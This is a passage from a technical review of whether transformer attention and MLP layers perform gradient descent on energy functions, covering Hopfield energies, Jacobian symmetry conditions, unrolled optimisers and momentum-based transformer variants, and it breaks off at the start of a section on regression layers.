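Neither of the two losses that a softmax head minimises explains why the layer then adds the head's output to the token vector. The addition is a gradient descent step on the token vector only if the output is the negative gradient of some energy. Such an energy exists for some weight matrices but not for most.

### The energy behind one head

Let x be the token that the layer updates and h₁, …, h_N the tokens it attends to, which we hold fixed for now. For a square matrix A and a temperature τ, define

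E(x) = −τ log Σⱼ exp(xᵀA hⱼ/τ)

If one score xᵀA hⱼ is much larger than the others, E is close to minus that score. The energy is therefore low when x matches at least one context token well. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum in the denominator, and each exponential contributes a factor A hⱼ/τ, so

∇E(x) = −Σⱼ pⱼ A hⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(xᵀA hⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(xᵀA hₗ/τ)

These pⱼ are softmax weights. A gradient step of size 1 gives

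x ← x + Σⱼ pⱼ A hⱼ

which is softmax attention with a residual connection. Xu and colleagues set A = W_QᵀW_K to find out which head this is. The score then equals q·kⱼ, and A hⱼ equals W_Qᵀkⱼ. The head must therefore use its keys as values and its transposed query matrix as the output projection. Setting τ = √d gives the usual scaling, a causal mask only shortens the sum, and several heads simply add their energies.

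This energy is concave, so it lies below each of its tangents. A step along the negative gradient therefore lowers it whatever the step size, and the layer can't overshoot. But the energy has no minimum, because it falls without limit as x grows in the direction of any A hⱼ. Repeating the step would make the token vector longer and longer.

### The Hopfield version

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, prevent this growth by adding ½‖x‖² to the energy. Their Hopfield network recalls a stored pattern by moving downhill from an incomplete or corrupted version of it. For stored patterns m₁, …, m_N, their energy is, up to a constant,

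E(x) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(mᵢ·x/τ) + ½‖x‖²

Its gradient is x − Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ. A step of size 1 cancels the old x completely and leaves

x ← Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ

This is attention without the residual connection. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) uses a smaller step, which gives (1 − α)x + α Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ. A transformer layer computes x + Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ, which no value of α gives. But that sum is twice the result of a step with α = ½, and the next layer's normalisation removes the factor of two.

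The full step never raises the energy, at any temperature. To show this, Ramsauer and colleagues split the energy into the concave log-sum-exp term and the convex ½‖x‖². Replacing the concave term with its tangent at the current x gives an upper bound that touches the energy at x. This bound is smallest at Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ, so moving there can't increase the energy.

Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that a single update can be enough to retrieve a pattern. They define the separation of a pattern mᵢ as mᵢ·mᵢ minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. If the query starts close enough to the pattern, the error after one update shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. The number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, but the guaranteed number is small at ordinary sizes. With their constants for 75 dimensions, the formula guarantees only about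 11 patterns, although the network may well store more.

### Retrieving one of two patterns

Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two entries of the query sum to one. They still sum to one after every update, so we only need to track D, the first entry minus the second. Each update replaces D with tanh(D/(2τ)).

| Temperature τ | Query | First entry after one update | After two | After three | Limit |
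|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/8 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.832 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.690 | 0.594 | 0.547 | 0.500 |

At the low temperature, one update retrieves the first pattern almost perfectly from the query (0.9, 0.1). Retrieving it from the more ambiguous query (0.6, 0.4) takes two updates, which lower the energy from −0.36 to −0.47 and then to −0.50.

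At τ = 1, even the query (0.9, 0.1) converges to the average of the two patterns. This happens whenever τ is above ½, because tanh(D/2τ) is then closer to zero than D. In Alswaidan and Varner's general version of this condition, the energy is strictly convex, and so has only one minimum, if τ exceeds half the squared largest singular value of the matrix of patterns. That singular value is 1 here, so the threshold is again ½. Standard attention with two-dimensional keys has τ = √2, so it would also end up at the average unless the query and key matrices enlarged the scores.

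Averaging also seems to be common in trained transformers. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers mostly average over all tokens, and heads in higher layers mostly average over a subset. Their one-update theorem covers the retrieval of a single pattern, which most of these heads do not appear to do.

### From a Hopfield update to a transformer head

*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that one Hopfield update matches attention for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity. People often omit these conditions and say only that one Hopfield update is attention.

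Ramsauer and colleagues apply the update to queries and keys produced by learned matrices. The update gives an average of the keys, which they then multiply by a value matrix. This multiplication takes the result out of the space in which the energy is defined, so the head's output is a linear function of a lower-energy point, not the point itself.

In this construction the values also come from the keys, whereas an ordinary head computes them directly from the tokens. This restricts the values, because a key usually has far fewer dimensions than a token. A 64-dimensional key, for example, has lost most of the information in a 768-dimensional token, and no value matrix can recover it.

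A Hopfield network also repeats the same update until it settles, whereas a transformer layer runs once and the next layer has different weights and therefore a different energy. This difference matters less when the patterns are well separated, because by the one-update theorem further updates would change little. For the query (0.6, 0.4), however, stopping after one update leaves a noticeable error.

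### When an update is a gradient

We can test whether any energy could produce a given update by checking whether the update's Jacobian is symmetric. Let F(x) be the vector that a layer adds to x, so that its Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives ∂F_a/∂x_b. If F is the negative gradient of an energy, the Jacobian is symmetric because ∂F_a/∂x_b and ∂F_b/∂x_a are the same second derivative taken in a different order. The converse also holds if x can be any vector. For example, F(x) = (−x₂, x₁) fails the test because the two derivatives are −1 and 1. Following this update in small steps leads around a circle back to the start, which would be impossible if every step lowered an energy.

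For one head with a fixed context, write

F(x) = B Σⱼ pⱼ hⱼ

where B is the output-value product, the output projection times W_V. The derivative of pⱼ is pⱼA(hⱼ − h̄)/τ, where h̄ = Σⱼ pⱼhⱼ is the average context token. The Jacobian is therefore

J = (1/τ) B C Aᵀ, with C = Σⱼ pⱼ (hⱼ − h̄)(hⱼ − h̄)ᵀ

The matrix C is the covariance of the context tokens under the attention weights, so it is symmetric. If B = cA for some number c, then J = (c/τ)ACAᵀ is symmetric too.

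No other B works for every context if A has rank at least two. In a context of two tokens that differ by u, C is a multiple of uuᵀ, and J is a multiple of (Bu)(Au)ᵀ. J is symmetric only if Bu and Au lie along the same line or one of them is zero. Since u can be any vector, B must be a multiple of A.

A head therefore follows the gradient of an energy only if its output-value product is proportional to its query-key product. The separate matrices needn't be equal, because only their products affect the head. If the constant of proportionality c is negative, the head moves the token up the energy, away from the tokens it attends to. In a layer with several heads, each can have its own c.

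This condition is severe because A determines which tokens the head attends to and B determines what it writes, and the two are often unrelated. For example, the copying layer of von Oswald and colleagues compares positions but copies labels, so its update is not descent on any energy.

Linear attention has the Jacobian BSAᵀ, where S = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, so it has to meet the same condition, and their regression layer does not. In their construction, the update to a token's label depends on the input stored in the token, but the update to the input does not depend on the label. The layer takes an exact gradient step on the implicit model's weights, but the resulting change to the token is not a gradient step on any energy.

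### What a preconditioner allows

If the layer takes the step −η∇E, where η is now a matrix that acts as a preconditioner, the condition relaxes to B = ηA up to a constant. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition for a language model whose layers are designed to follow an energy.

For small steps without normalisation, they show that the energy can't increase if the symmetric part of η, (η + ηᵀ)/2, has no negative eigenvalues. The antisymmetric part can be anything, since it only moves the token along a contour of equal energy. If η is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, we can also view the step as ordinary descent with a different measure of distance. In the geometric terms of Bethencourt de León and Holm, η is the inverse of the metric.

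Heads are narrower than tokens, so A maps many directions to zero and isn't invertible. If it were, we could always choose η = BA⁻¹, and only the condition on the eigenvalues of η would remain. Instead, B = ηA has to map those directions to zero too, so the values must be a linear function of the keys. A head that matches on position and copies content still fails, whatever preconditioner we choose.

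The preconditioners of Xu and colleagues do not guarantee descent either. They are symmetric, but training can give them negative eigenvalues, and each head has its own, so one head's step may raise the combined energy. Xu and colleagues present them as a learned, low-compute substitute for curvature information.

### Position codes and normalisation

Many language models, including Llama, use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the query-key product becomes

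A = W_Qᵀ R(i)ᵀR(j) W_K

where R(i) is the rotation for position i. The same rotations appear in the gradient, so the head would have to rotate each value by the distance between the two tokens. Ordinary rotary attention leaves the values alone, and one fixed B can't be proportional to a different A at every distance.

Rotating the values would fix this, but every token would then need a separate value for each query, which Xu and colleagues point out takes much more memory. They instead use ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. The penalty changes the attention weights but doesn't depend on x, so the update keeps the form of a gradient.

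Normalisation causes a different mismatch, because the layer computes its output from g, a rescaled copy of x, but adds the result to x. The update therefore follows the derivative of the energy with respect to g. The derivative with respect to x has no component along x, because normalisation undoes any change in the length of x. It also has an extra factor of diag(γ), where γ is the vector of learned scales that normalisation applies to the entries.

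Dehmamy and colleagues show that a token's energy still falls if η is a positive multiple of diag(γ), provided the earlier tokens have stopped moving. This restriction leaves one free number per layer instead of a full preconditioning matrix. They note that other choices may also converge, but they have no general proof. Normalisation helps in one respect, because it bounds the length of g and so keeps the energy from falling without limit.

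### Tokens that all move at once

All these derivations hold the context fixed, but a transformer layer updates every token at once. The original Hopfield network, whose units take the values +1 and −1, has a similar problem. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses that the network's convergence proof requires symmetric connections and updates to one unit at a time.

Consider two units that each copy the other, starting at +1 and −1. If only the first changes, both are −1 and the network settles. If both change at once, they swap values forever, even though their connection is symmetric.

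For a transformer, the natural candidate is the sum of all the tokens' energies,

E = −τ Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(xᵢᵀA xⱼ/τ)

Let pᵢⱼ be the attention that token i pays to token j. The gradient with respect to token m is

−Σⱼ pₘⱼ A xⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢₘ Aᵀxᵢ

The first sum is the attention update with its sign reversed. The second sum arises because token m is also a key for the other tokens. It includes a contribution from every token that attends to m, and an attention layer does not compute it.

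The missing term can be larger than the attention update, for example when two one-dimensional tokens have values 2 and 1, with A = 1 and τ = 1.

| | Token with value 2 | Token with value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention update | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| Missing part of the downhill step | 2.49 | 0.51 |

Both tokens pay most of their attention to the token with value 2, so attention leaves out more than half of that token's gradient.

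A layer can be designed to include the missing term. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), the Energy Transformer, for example, does gradient descent on a single engineered energy. But an ordinary language model can't include the term, because its causal mask lets token m act as a key only for later tokens. The term would carry information from those later tokens back to m, including the word the model should predict from m. Dehmamy and colleagues note that adding a causal mask to the Energy Transformer breaks its guarantee of descent.

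The Jacobian test shows that choosing a different energy wouldn't help. With a causal mask, moving a token can change the updates of later tokens but not those of earlier ones. The Jacobian of the joint update is therefore asymmetric whenever tokens influence one another, so the joint update is not the gradient of any function.

Dehmamy and colleagues instead give each token its own energy, which depends on the tokens before it. The first token can settle independently of the others, then the second can settle, and so on. Until the earlier tokens have settled, a later token's energy can rise, because changes in those tokens keep changing its energy function.

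They observed this in a model trained on nested arithmetic problems. After 30 repetitions of the same layer, the energy had fallen in every run, though individual tokens' energies went up and down along the way. The argument requires the same weights at every step, so it doesn't cover an ordinary stack of layers, where each layer would give every token a new energy.

### A gradient flow on the sphere

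Without a causal mask, there is an energy for which the missing term causes no trouble. Suppose A is symmetric and drop the logarithm:

G = −(τ/2) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(xᵢᵀA xⱼ/τ)

Every pair of different tokens now appears twice with the same value, so the gradient with respect to token m is

−Σⱼ exp(xₘᵀA xⱼ/τ) A xⱼ = −Zₘ Σⱼ pₘⱼ A xⱼ

where Zₘ is the sum that normalises the attention weights of token m. If B = A, attention therefore takes a gradient step on G, with a step size of 1/Zₘ for each token. In the example with values 2 and 1, the gradients have sizes 116.6 and 17.5. Dividing them by Z = 62.0 and Z = 10.1 gives 1.88 and 1.73 again, which are the attention updates.

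G has no lower bound if the tokens can grow, so theorists often keep them on a sphere of radius one, as an idealised form of normalisation. Each token then follows

dxᵢ/dt = c (I − xᵢxᵢᵀ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ A xⱼ

where t stands for depth and the bracket removes any motion that would change the token's length. This projection can't turn a downhill direction into an uphill one. Self-attention on the sphere is therefore a gradient flow if

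- the query-key product A is symmetric;
- the output-value product is a positive multiple of A;
- every token attends to every token, without a mask;
- and the weights are the same at every depth.

Bethencourt de León and Holm describe a related result by Burger and colleagues (2025), who treat normalised tokens as a continuous distribution and also require the interaction and value matrices to be symmetric and compatible. They also cite Geshkovski and colleagues, who model tokens as interacting particles and find that the tokens form clusters.

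We would expect descent on G to cluster the tokens. If A is the identity, G is lowest when all tokens are the same. Close to this minimum, the tokens would be nearly identical, so a useful transformer presumably has to stop well before reaching it.

### Symmetry in trained models

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured one of these conditions, the symmetry of the query-key product, in many pretrained models. They split this product matrix into symmetric and antisymmetric parts and compared their squared sizes. The resulting score is positive if the symmetric part is larger, and it is zero at the start of training, when the weights are random.

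The matrix was more symmetric in encoder models such as BERT, which read text in both directions, than in decoder models such as GPT, which predict the next token. The difference appeared across model families and in models for images and audio. Saponati and colleagues attribute it to the training task. In an encoder, either token of a pair can help predict the other, so on average training on the pair changes the matrix roughly symmetrically. In a decoder, only the earlier token can help predict the later one. In the 12-layer models they trained, the decoders ended up with almost no overall symmetry, and the middle layers had strong antisymmetric parts.

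Symmetry is therefore more common in models without a causal mask, the only ones where G could apply, but even there it is only partial. Saponati and colleagues also trained encoders whose query-key products started out exactly symmetric. On Wikipedia text, a four-layer model then reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% fewer epochs, and a 12-layer model in 20% fewer. On a smaller dataset of online comments, the 12-layer model gained nothing. The matrices lost some symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than those with a random start. Approximate symmetry seems to help these models learn, but a gradient flow needs exact symmetry, which training doesn't preserve.

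For models with rotary encodings, the measurement is also less informative than it looks, because the product W_QᵀW_K gives the attention scores only at distance zero, when a token attends to itself.

The more basic condition is that the output-value product is proportional to the query-key product, which is required even for a single token with a fixed context. Saponati and colleagues set the value matrix aside, so their scores don't test this condition. It would take little compute to test it by flattening A and B into vectors and computing their cosine similarity for every head. The result would be exactly 1 for a head that moves downhill on an energy, or −1 for one that moves uphill. For two unrelated matrices and tokens with 768 entries, its magnitude would typically be about 0.001.

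Even if the similarity is low, a head's update could still be a preconditioned step on this energy. One could test for this by trying to predict each head's values from its keys with a linear map. If the prediction fails, no preconditioner can turn the head's update into such a step.

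## A whole transformer as an unrolled optimiser

Even if every attention head lowered the energy of the tokens, the MLP that follows or the next layer could raise it again. A whole transformer is therefore an optimiser only if a single objective covers attention, the MLP and the sequence of layers. Several groups have designed transformers that come close to this, but we can learn less from them than we might hope about ordinary transformers.

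### From an algorithm to a network

Unrolled optimisation turns each iteration of an optimiser into a layer. In sparse coding, the classic example, the aim is to write a signal s as a combination Dy of a few columns of a matrix D. If the entries of y can't be negative, one iteration is

y ← ReLU(y − η(Dᵀ(Dy − s) + λ))

The inner bracket contains the gradient of the squared error and a constant λ that pushes every entry towards zero. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each iteration applies a linear map followed by a simple non-linear function, as a basic neural network layer does. Training can then adjust D, η and λ.

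Yang and colleagues describe the result as two nested problems. The forward pass approximately minimises an energy function of the token vectors, and the weights determine that function. Training adjusts the weights so that low-energy token vectors are useful for a task such as classification.

But training rewards only performance on the task, so the learned weights may violate the conditions under which the layers lower the energy. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) gives this as one reason why earlier unrolled transformers did not improve steadily from layer to layer once trained. Even when a layer is derived from an energy, one therefore has to measure the energy in the trained model to check that the layer lowers it.

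### One energy for attention and the MLP

Yang and colleagues built an energy for a simplified layer without a causal mask. The layer has softmax attention, a single weight matrix in place of the MLP's two, and a ReLU. The attention term of the energy is

E₁ = −Σ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

summed over all pairs of different tokens, so it is lower when tokens are closer together. Each term is a concave function of the squared distance, so replacing it with its tangent gives an upper bound, as it did for the Hopfield energy. Here the bound is a weighted sum of squared distances with weights γᵢⱼ = exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). A gradient step on this bound, with a step size of 1/Σⱼ γᵢⱼ for token i, gives

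yᵢ ← Σⱼ γᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ γᵢⱼ

where the sums include token i itself with a weight of 1. If all tokens have the same length, these are the softmax weights for the scores yᵢ·yⱼ. Other functions of the distance give other kinds of attention. For tokens of length one, for example, log(1 + ½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) gives weights proportional to 1/(2 − yᵢ·yⱼ).

Learned weights enter through the change of coordinates y = Wz. The scores become zᵢᵀAzⱼ, where A = WᵀW, and the values remain the tokens z. The resulting update is a preconditioned step, with A⁻¹ as the preconditioner.

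Yang and colleagues also add a penalty, ½Σ‖yᵢ‖², and claim in a theorem that the update lowers the total. The theorem is wrong as stated because the update depends only on the differences between tokens, not on their distance from zero. For example, three one-dimensional tokens at 30, 31 and 31 move to 30.55, 30.77 and 30.77, which lowers the attention term by 0.74 but raises the penalty by 2.22. The theorem holds for the attention term alone, and for the total if we leave token i out of the sum in the numerator.

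The second term of the energy is E₂ = ½Σ yᵢᵀMyᵢ, where M is a symmetric matrix. A gradient step of size α on E₂ multiplies each token yᵢ by I − αM. ReLU enforces a constraint that gives infinite energy to any vector with a negative entry, by moving each vector to the nearest one without negative entries. Normalisation, which divides a vector u by its length, is also a gradient step, of size 1 on ½‖u‖² − ‖u‖, which is lowest when the length is 1.

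### Why alternating steps can raise the sum

The layer takes a step on the attention term, then a step on the MLP term from wherever the first step ended. If we call the two terms f and g and use the same step size α for both, the result is

y − α∇f(y) − α∇g(y − α∇f(y))

An ordinary gradient step on f + g would evaluate both gradients at y. Because of this difference, Yang and colleagues call the method alternating inexact minimisation.

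Suppose y is a single number, f = ½y² and g = ½(y − 2)². Their sum is lowest at y = 1. With step size α = ½, the first step halves y and the second moves it halfway to 2. Together they replace y with y/4 + 1. Starting from 5, y goes to 2.25, 1.56 and 1.39, and the sum falls from 17 to 2.56, 1.32 and 1.15. But the sequence converges to 4/3 instead of 1. At 4/3, the first step moves y down to 2/3 and the second moves it back. If y starts at the minimum, it moves to 1.25 and the sum rises from 1 to 1.06. Smaller steps reduce the error, and with α = 0.1 the limit is 1.05.

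Yang and colleagues prove that, for convex f and g and small enough steps, the sum does not rise if

αL‖∇f(y)‖ ≤ ‖∇f(y) + ∇g(y)‖

where L limits how fast ∇g can change. (Their theorem also covers unequal step sizes.) The condition fails where the two gradients nearly cancel, which happens close to the minimum of the sum. In the example it holds for y ≤ 0.8 and y ≥ 4/3, and between these values the sum does rise. Adding the ReLU requires a further condition, that it doesn't cut off too much of the step. This can fail when many entries are already close to zero.

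The attention term isn't convex, so the guarantee for the transformer relies on a convex upper bound. The layer also takes a large step by replacing each token completely with an average. A smaller step would strengthen the guarantee and, as with the Hopfield update, bring back a residual connection.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to verify on real data, so they measured the energy instead. They used a 12-layer model with symmetric weights and two datasets of film reviews labelled by sentiment. The energy, averaged over 200 test examples, fell at every layer. It fell with both random and trained weights, so the descent seems to come from the layer's design rather than from training. For the trained model, they changed the penalty to keep tokens close to the input instead of close to zero, because trained tokens can otherwise collapse.

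### Asymmetric weights

The model needs symmetric weights because the gradient of ½yᵀWy is ½(W + Wᵀ)y, in which any antisymmetric part of W cancels. Yang and colleagues leave the problem of this restriction largely open, but cite work showing that symmetric matrices can imitate asymmetric ones if the token vectors are wider. For example, the symmetric matrix [0, Wᵀ; W, 0] sends (y, 0) to (0, Wy) for any matrix W. They also note that a finite stack of layers with shared weights can imitate a stack with separate weights. This can be done by giving each layer its own part of a wider vector.

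The energy is defined for the wider network, not the original transformer, and it depends on entries that the original token vectors don't have. We therefore couldn't evaluate it on an ordinary model's tokens to see whether their updates lower it.

### The energy of an ordinary MLP

An ordinary MLP adds W₂σ(W₁x) to the token, where σ is the non-linear function. W₁ is the up projection, which produces a longer vector of hidden units, and W₂ is the down projection. Consider the energy

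E(x) = −Σₘ F((W₁x)ₘ), with F′ = σ

where m runs over the hidden units. By the chain rule, the negative gradient is W₁ᵀσ(W₁x). The MLP is therefore a gradient step of size 1 if W₂ = W₁ᵀ, so that the down projection is the transpose of the up projection. For ReLU, F(z) is ½z² when z is positive and zero otherwise.

We can also multiply each hidden unit's term in the energy by its own constant, but without a preconditioner there is no further freedom. When x crosses the point at which one ReLU unit switches on, the Jacobian of the update changes by the outer product of that unit's output weights and input weights. For the update to be a gradient step, this product must be symmetric, so the two weight vectors must point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. A unit that detects one feature and adds a different one therefore does not follow the gradient of any energy.

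Llama and many other language models use a gated MLP, which computes W_d(γ ∘ σ(W_u x)), where γ = W_g x is the gate and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Xu and colleagues derive it from the energy −γ·φ(W_u x), with φ′ = σ. This requires W_d = W_uᵀ and a gate that stays fixed during the step. If the gate changed with x, the gradient would include a second term, W_gᵀφ(W_u x), which the MLP doesn't compute. Each layer computes a new gate, so even two consecutive MLPs with identical weights would generally descend different energies.

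### Layers designed from an objective

CRATE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a transformer as a way of compressing and denoising tokens. Its layers aim to increase an objective called the sparse rate reduction,

R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where Z contains all the token vectors. R estimates how many bits it takes to encode the tokens to a given precision. R_c does the same after projecting them onto several learned subspaces, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The objective thus favours tokens that are spread out overall, compact within each subspace, and sparse. The attention step approximately lowers R_c, with one head per subspace and the same matrix for queries, keys and values. A sparse-coding step replaces the MLP. According to Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues, trained CRATE models did not make steady progress from layer to layer. Each layer also learns its own subspaces,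 so the objective changes with depth.

The Energy Transformer of Hoover and colleagues (2023) uses the same objective throughout. It adds an MLP energy like the one above to the attention energies of all tokens, takes a gradient step on the sum, and repeats the same block. With small enough steps, the energy falls by construction. Dehmamy and colleagues explain that this suits tasks such as filling in missing patches of an image, where the visible tokens hardly change while the masked ones are adjusted to fit them. In a language model, by contrast, every token has to turn into the one that follows it.

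Dehmamy and colleagues designed *NRGPT* for that setting. Each token has its own energy, which is the sum of an attention term and an MLP term. A layer computes the gradients of both terms at the same normalised token vector and adds them, which avoids the error of alternating steps. It multiplies both gradients by a matrix η, so the MLP's second matrix must be ηW₁ᵀ. All layers share the same weights, but each can have its own step size.

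The total energy fell in the arithmetic experiment described earlier, but Dehmamy and colleagues also report that the conditions for gradient descent don't necessarily give the best-performing models. Good performance is therefore poor evidence that a model descends its energy, even when its designers built it around an energy function.

Energy-Based Transformers (Gladstone et al., 2025) have a confusingly similar name. Here the transformer takes the text and a candidate for the next token, and outputs a single number, the candidate's energy. The model then improves the candidate by gradient descent on this energy, so every step requires running and differentiating the whole network. The layers compute the energy together and need not perform descent steps individually, whereas an *NRGPT* layer computes the gradient of an energy.

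### Changing the optimiser

One can also keep ordinary attention and MLPs and change only how their outputs update the tokens. If plain addition corresponds to gradient descent, a better optimiser might make a better transformer. *YuriiFormer* uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which gives each token a second vector v, its velocity:

v ← βv + γ f(x + μv)

x ← x + v

Here f is attention in the first half of the layer and the MLP in the second, and β, γ and μ are learned numbers. The velocity carries earlier updates forward, and f is evaluated slightly ahead of the token's current position. Setting β = μ = 0 and γ = 1 gives the ordinary residual update.

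Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, extend this to the triple momentum method, which multiplies v by a fourth learned number before adding it to x. They also tried layers based on Adam, Muon and other optimisers that rescale the gradient.

Both papers trained GPT-style models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The momentum models were trained on the same amount of text as the baselines. The table lists their best validation losses converted to perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

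| Experiment | Text | Baseline size | Baseline perplexity | Nesterov | Triple momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *YuriiFormer* | TinyStories | 124M | 3.02 | 2.94 | – |
| *YuriiFormer* | OpenWebText | 124M | 19.9 | 18.5 | – |
| *YuriiFormer* | OpenWebText | 354M | 15.8 | 14.9 | – |
| Gai and colleagues | TinyStories | 124M | 3.18 | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| Gai and colleagues | OpenWebText | 124M | 20.2 | 18.9 | 18.8 |

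The gains are consistent and carry over modestly to other tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, the smaller *YuriiFormer* model scored 31.8%, compared with 30.0% for its baseline, with standard errors of 0.5 points.

However, the momentum models are larger than their baselines because they take their starting velocities from a separate embedding table. This adds 38.6 million weights to the small model and 51.5 million to the larger one. The sizes stated in *YuriiFormer* exclude these weights, but Gai and colleagues count them. As a control, they widened the standard model to the same total of about 163 million weights. This closed about 40% of the gap on TinyStories, so size explains some but not most of the gain there. They ran this control only on TinyStories, although the gain on OpenWebText is larger.

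Gai and colleagues also tested which part of the optimiser matters. On OpenWebText, a simple velocity without the look-ahead lowered the loss from 3.008 to 2.945, which is 85% of the gain from triple momentum. Rescaling each entry of the update, as Adam does, raised the loss to 3.015 without momentum and to 2.991 with it. They suggest that when the entries have similar sizes, rescaling multiplies them all by nearly the same number, and the normalisation that follows cancels this out.

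Momentum could help for reasons unrelated to any energy. Apart from normalisation, the velocity is a weighted sum of all earlier attention and MLP outputs, with more weight on recent ones, so it gives each layer a second record of what earlier layers computed. Gai and colleagues themselves link the improvement to a change in how small disturbances spread through the layers.

Another variant in *YuriiFormer*, based on Hamiltonian mechanics, subtracts the attention and MLP outputs from the velocity instead of adding them. Its best loss on TinyStories was 1.080, compared with 1.078 for the Nesterov version. Subtracting can work about as well as adding because the output matrices are unconstrained, so training can reverse their signs. We therefore can't tell from an update rule's success whether the layers move down an energy or up it.

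### Tied weights and repeated steps

Xu and colleagues also redesign the attention and MLP, tying the matrices as the energies require. This cuts the number of weights by about half in attention and a third in the MLP. They compare these layers with Llama-style layers of the same dimensions, in models with roughly 100 million weights. They train both models in each pair on the same number of tokens, chosen to be compute-optimal for the Llama-style baseline.

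Tied attention raised perplexity only slightly. Tied MLPs did worse, and widening them to make up for the lost weights helped modestly but required more computation. Xu and colleagues mostly used settings tuned for the Llama models, which may have disadvantaged the tied layers.

The query-key product A has low rank because heads are narrow, so a diagonal matrix was added to it, which proved essential. In a tied head, the diagonal matrix may also help by letting the head pass on information from every entry of a token.

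The energy view also motivates taking several steps within a layer. Xu and colleagues repeat the update to x while keeping the context tokens and the gate fixed, so every step uses the same energy. Two steps were consistently better than one. With two steps, tied attention could outperform the Llama baseline despite having fewer weights, and tied MLPs came close to it. Applying the same layer twice brought little or no gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. Using the same energy for both steps seems to matter.

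Taking three or more steps brought no consistent gain in language modelling, although more steps should help if lower energy is always better. Up to eight steps did help on a synthetic problem. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of gain in language modelling to the difficulty of training through many repeated steps. Their learned preconditioners added little, and Adam-style rescaling similarly failed to help in Gai and colleagues' work. When Xu and colleagues replaced all attention and MLP layers with tied versions that took two steps each, the perplexity was comparable to that of the Llama models.

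### Does training as well make it an optimiser?

The experiments show only that a transformer can do well under these constraints. Even if tied transformers train about as well as ordinary ones, it doesn't follow that ordinary transformers are optimisers too. To infer that, we would also need to know that training without the constraints produces weights that nearly satisfy them.

This is easy to check. For the MLP, one could compute the cosine similarity between each hidden unit's input and output weights in a pretrained model. (In a gated MLP, the input weights are those of the up projection.) Values close to 1 would support the energy reading, and values close to −1 would mean that the unit moves tokens in a direction that increases its energy. As with attention, low values would not rule out a preconditioned step.

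Ordinary transformers may also have more weights than they need, in which case other ways of tying them might work just as well. A good control would tie values to queries and the output projection to keys. This saves the same number of weights but makes the output-value product equal to Aᵀ, so the update is generally not a gradient. If this model did as well as Xu and colleagues' version, the energy would explain little of the result.

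The momentum results support an even weaker conclusion about ordinary transformers, because they show that changing the update rule improves the model. *YuriiFormer* presents optimisation algorithms as design analogies and does not claim that transformers consistently minimise or maximise a single energy.

### A different energy in every layer

Even if every layer in a pretrained model followed the gradient of an energy, each would have its own energy because the layers have separate weights. The first layer would take one step on E₁ and the second one step on E₂, so the second step could undo the first. In the example with f and g, y ended up alternating between 2/3 and 4/3 even though every step lowered the function it was meant to lower.

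Most of the optimisation view's appeal depends on a fixed objective, meaning that every layer minimises the same energy. Extra layers then bring the tokens closer to a minimum, and theorems about Nesterov's method give the rate. If each layer has its own energy, there is no common minimum to approach and those theorems don't apply. *NRGPT* keeps the objective fixed by sharing weights across layers, but only by departing from a standard transformer.

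Neighbouring layers might have similar energies, so that the tokens descend an energy that changes slowly with depth. One could test this by evaluating a middle layer's energy on the token vectors from the layers around it. If that energy kept falling for several layers before and after, the stack would behave like an optimiser, at least locally. If it fell only at its own layer, calling depth a sequence of iterations would add nothing to the description of single layers.

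Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues measured a simpler quantity, the task loss after each layer. They trained RoBERTa, a standard 24-layer encoder, to classify film reviews. The loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19. This doesn't rule out a hidden energy, because ordinary training doesn't require the middle layers to produce usable answers. Fu and colleagues found that predictions improved with depth in their regression transformers, but only after they retrained the readout for each layer.

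Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues then trained the model under a constraint that each layer reduce the average loss by a certain fraction. The constrained model improved steadily with depth, did about as well as the unconstrained model on clean text, and lost less accuracy when they added noise to the token embeddings. A standard architecture can therefore learn to make steady progress from layer to layer, but in this experiment it did so only when training required it. The loss that falls is the outer loss averaged over many reviews, so it can rise for any single review and is not an energy that the forward pass minimises.

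## Layers built to solve a regression as they read

Some newer sequence layers are designed to solve a regression problem as they read. As each token arrives, the layer updates a small model that predicts values from keys, then applies this model to the token's query vector. The designers programmed these optimisation steps, so we don't have to infer them from trained weights. It is less clear whether solving the regression is what makes these layers useful, and experiments on one family of them suggest that it may not be.

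### Three choices that define a layer

Wang and colleagues start from associative recall, the ability to bring back something from earlier in a text when a related cue appears. If a text contains the phrase "Hakuna Matata" and later the word "Hakuna", a model can predict the next word by looking up what followed "Hakuna" before. A layer can do this by fitting a function m to the keys and values it has read so far, and then computing m(q). The fit minimises

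½ Σᵢ γᵢ ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

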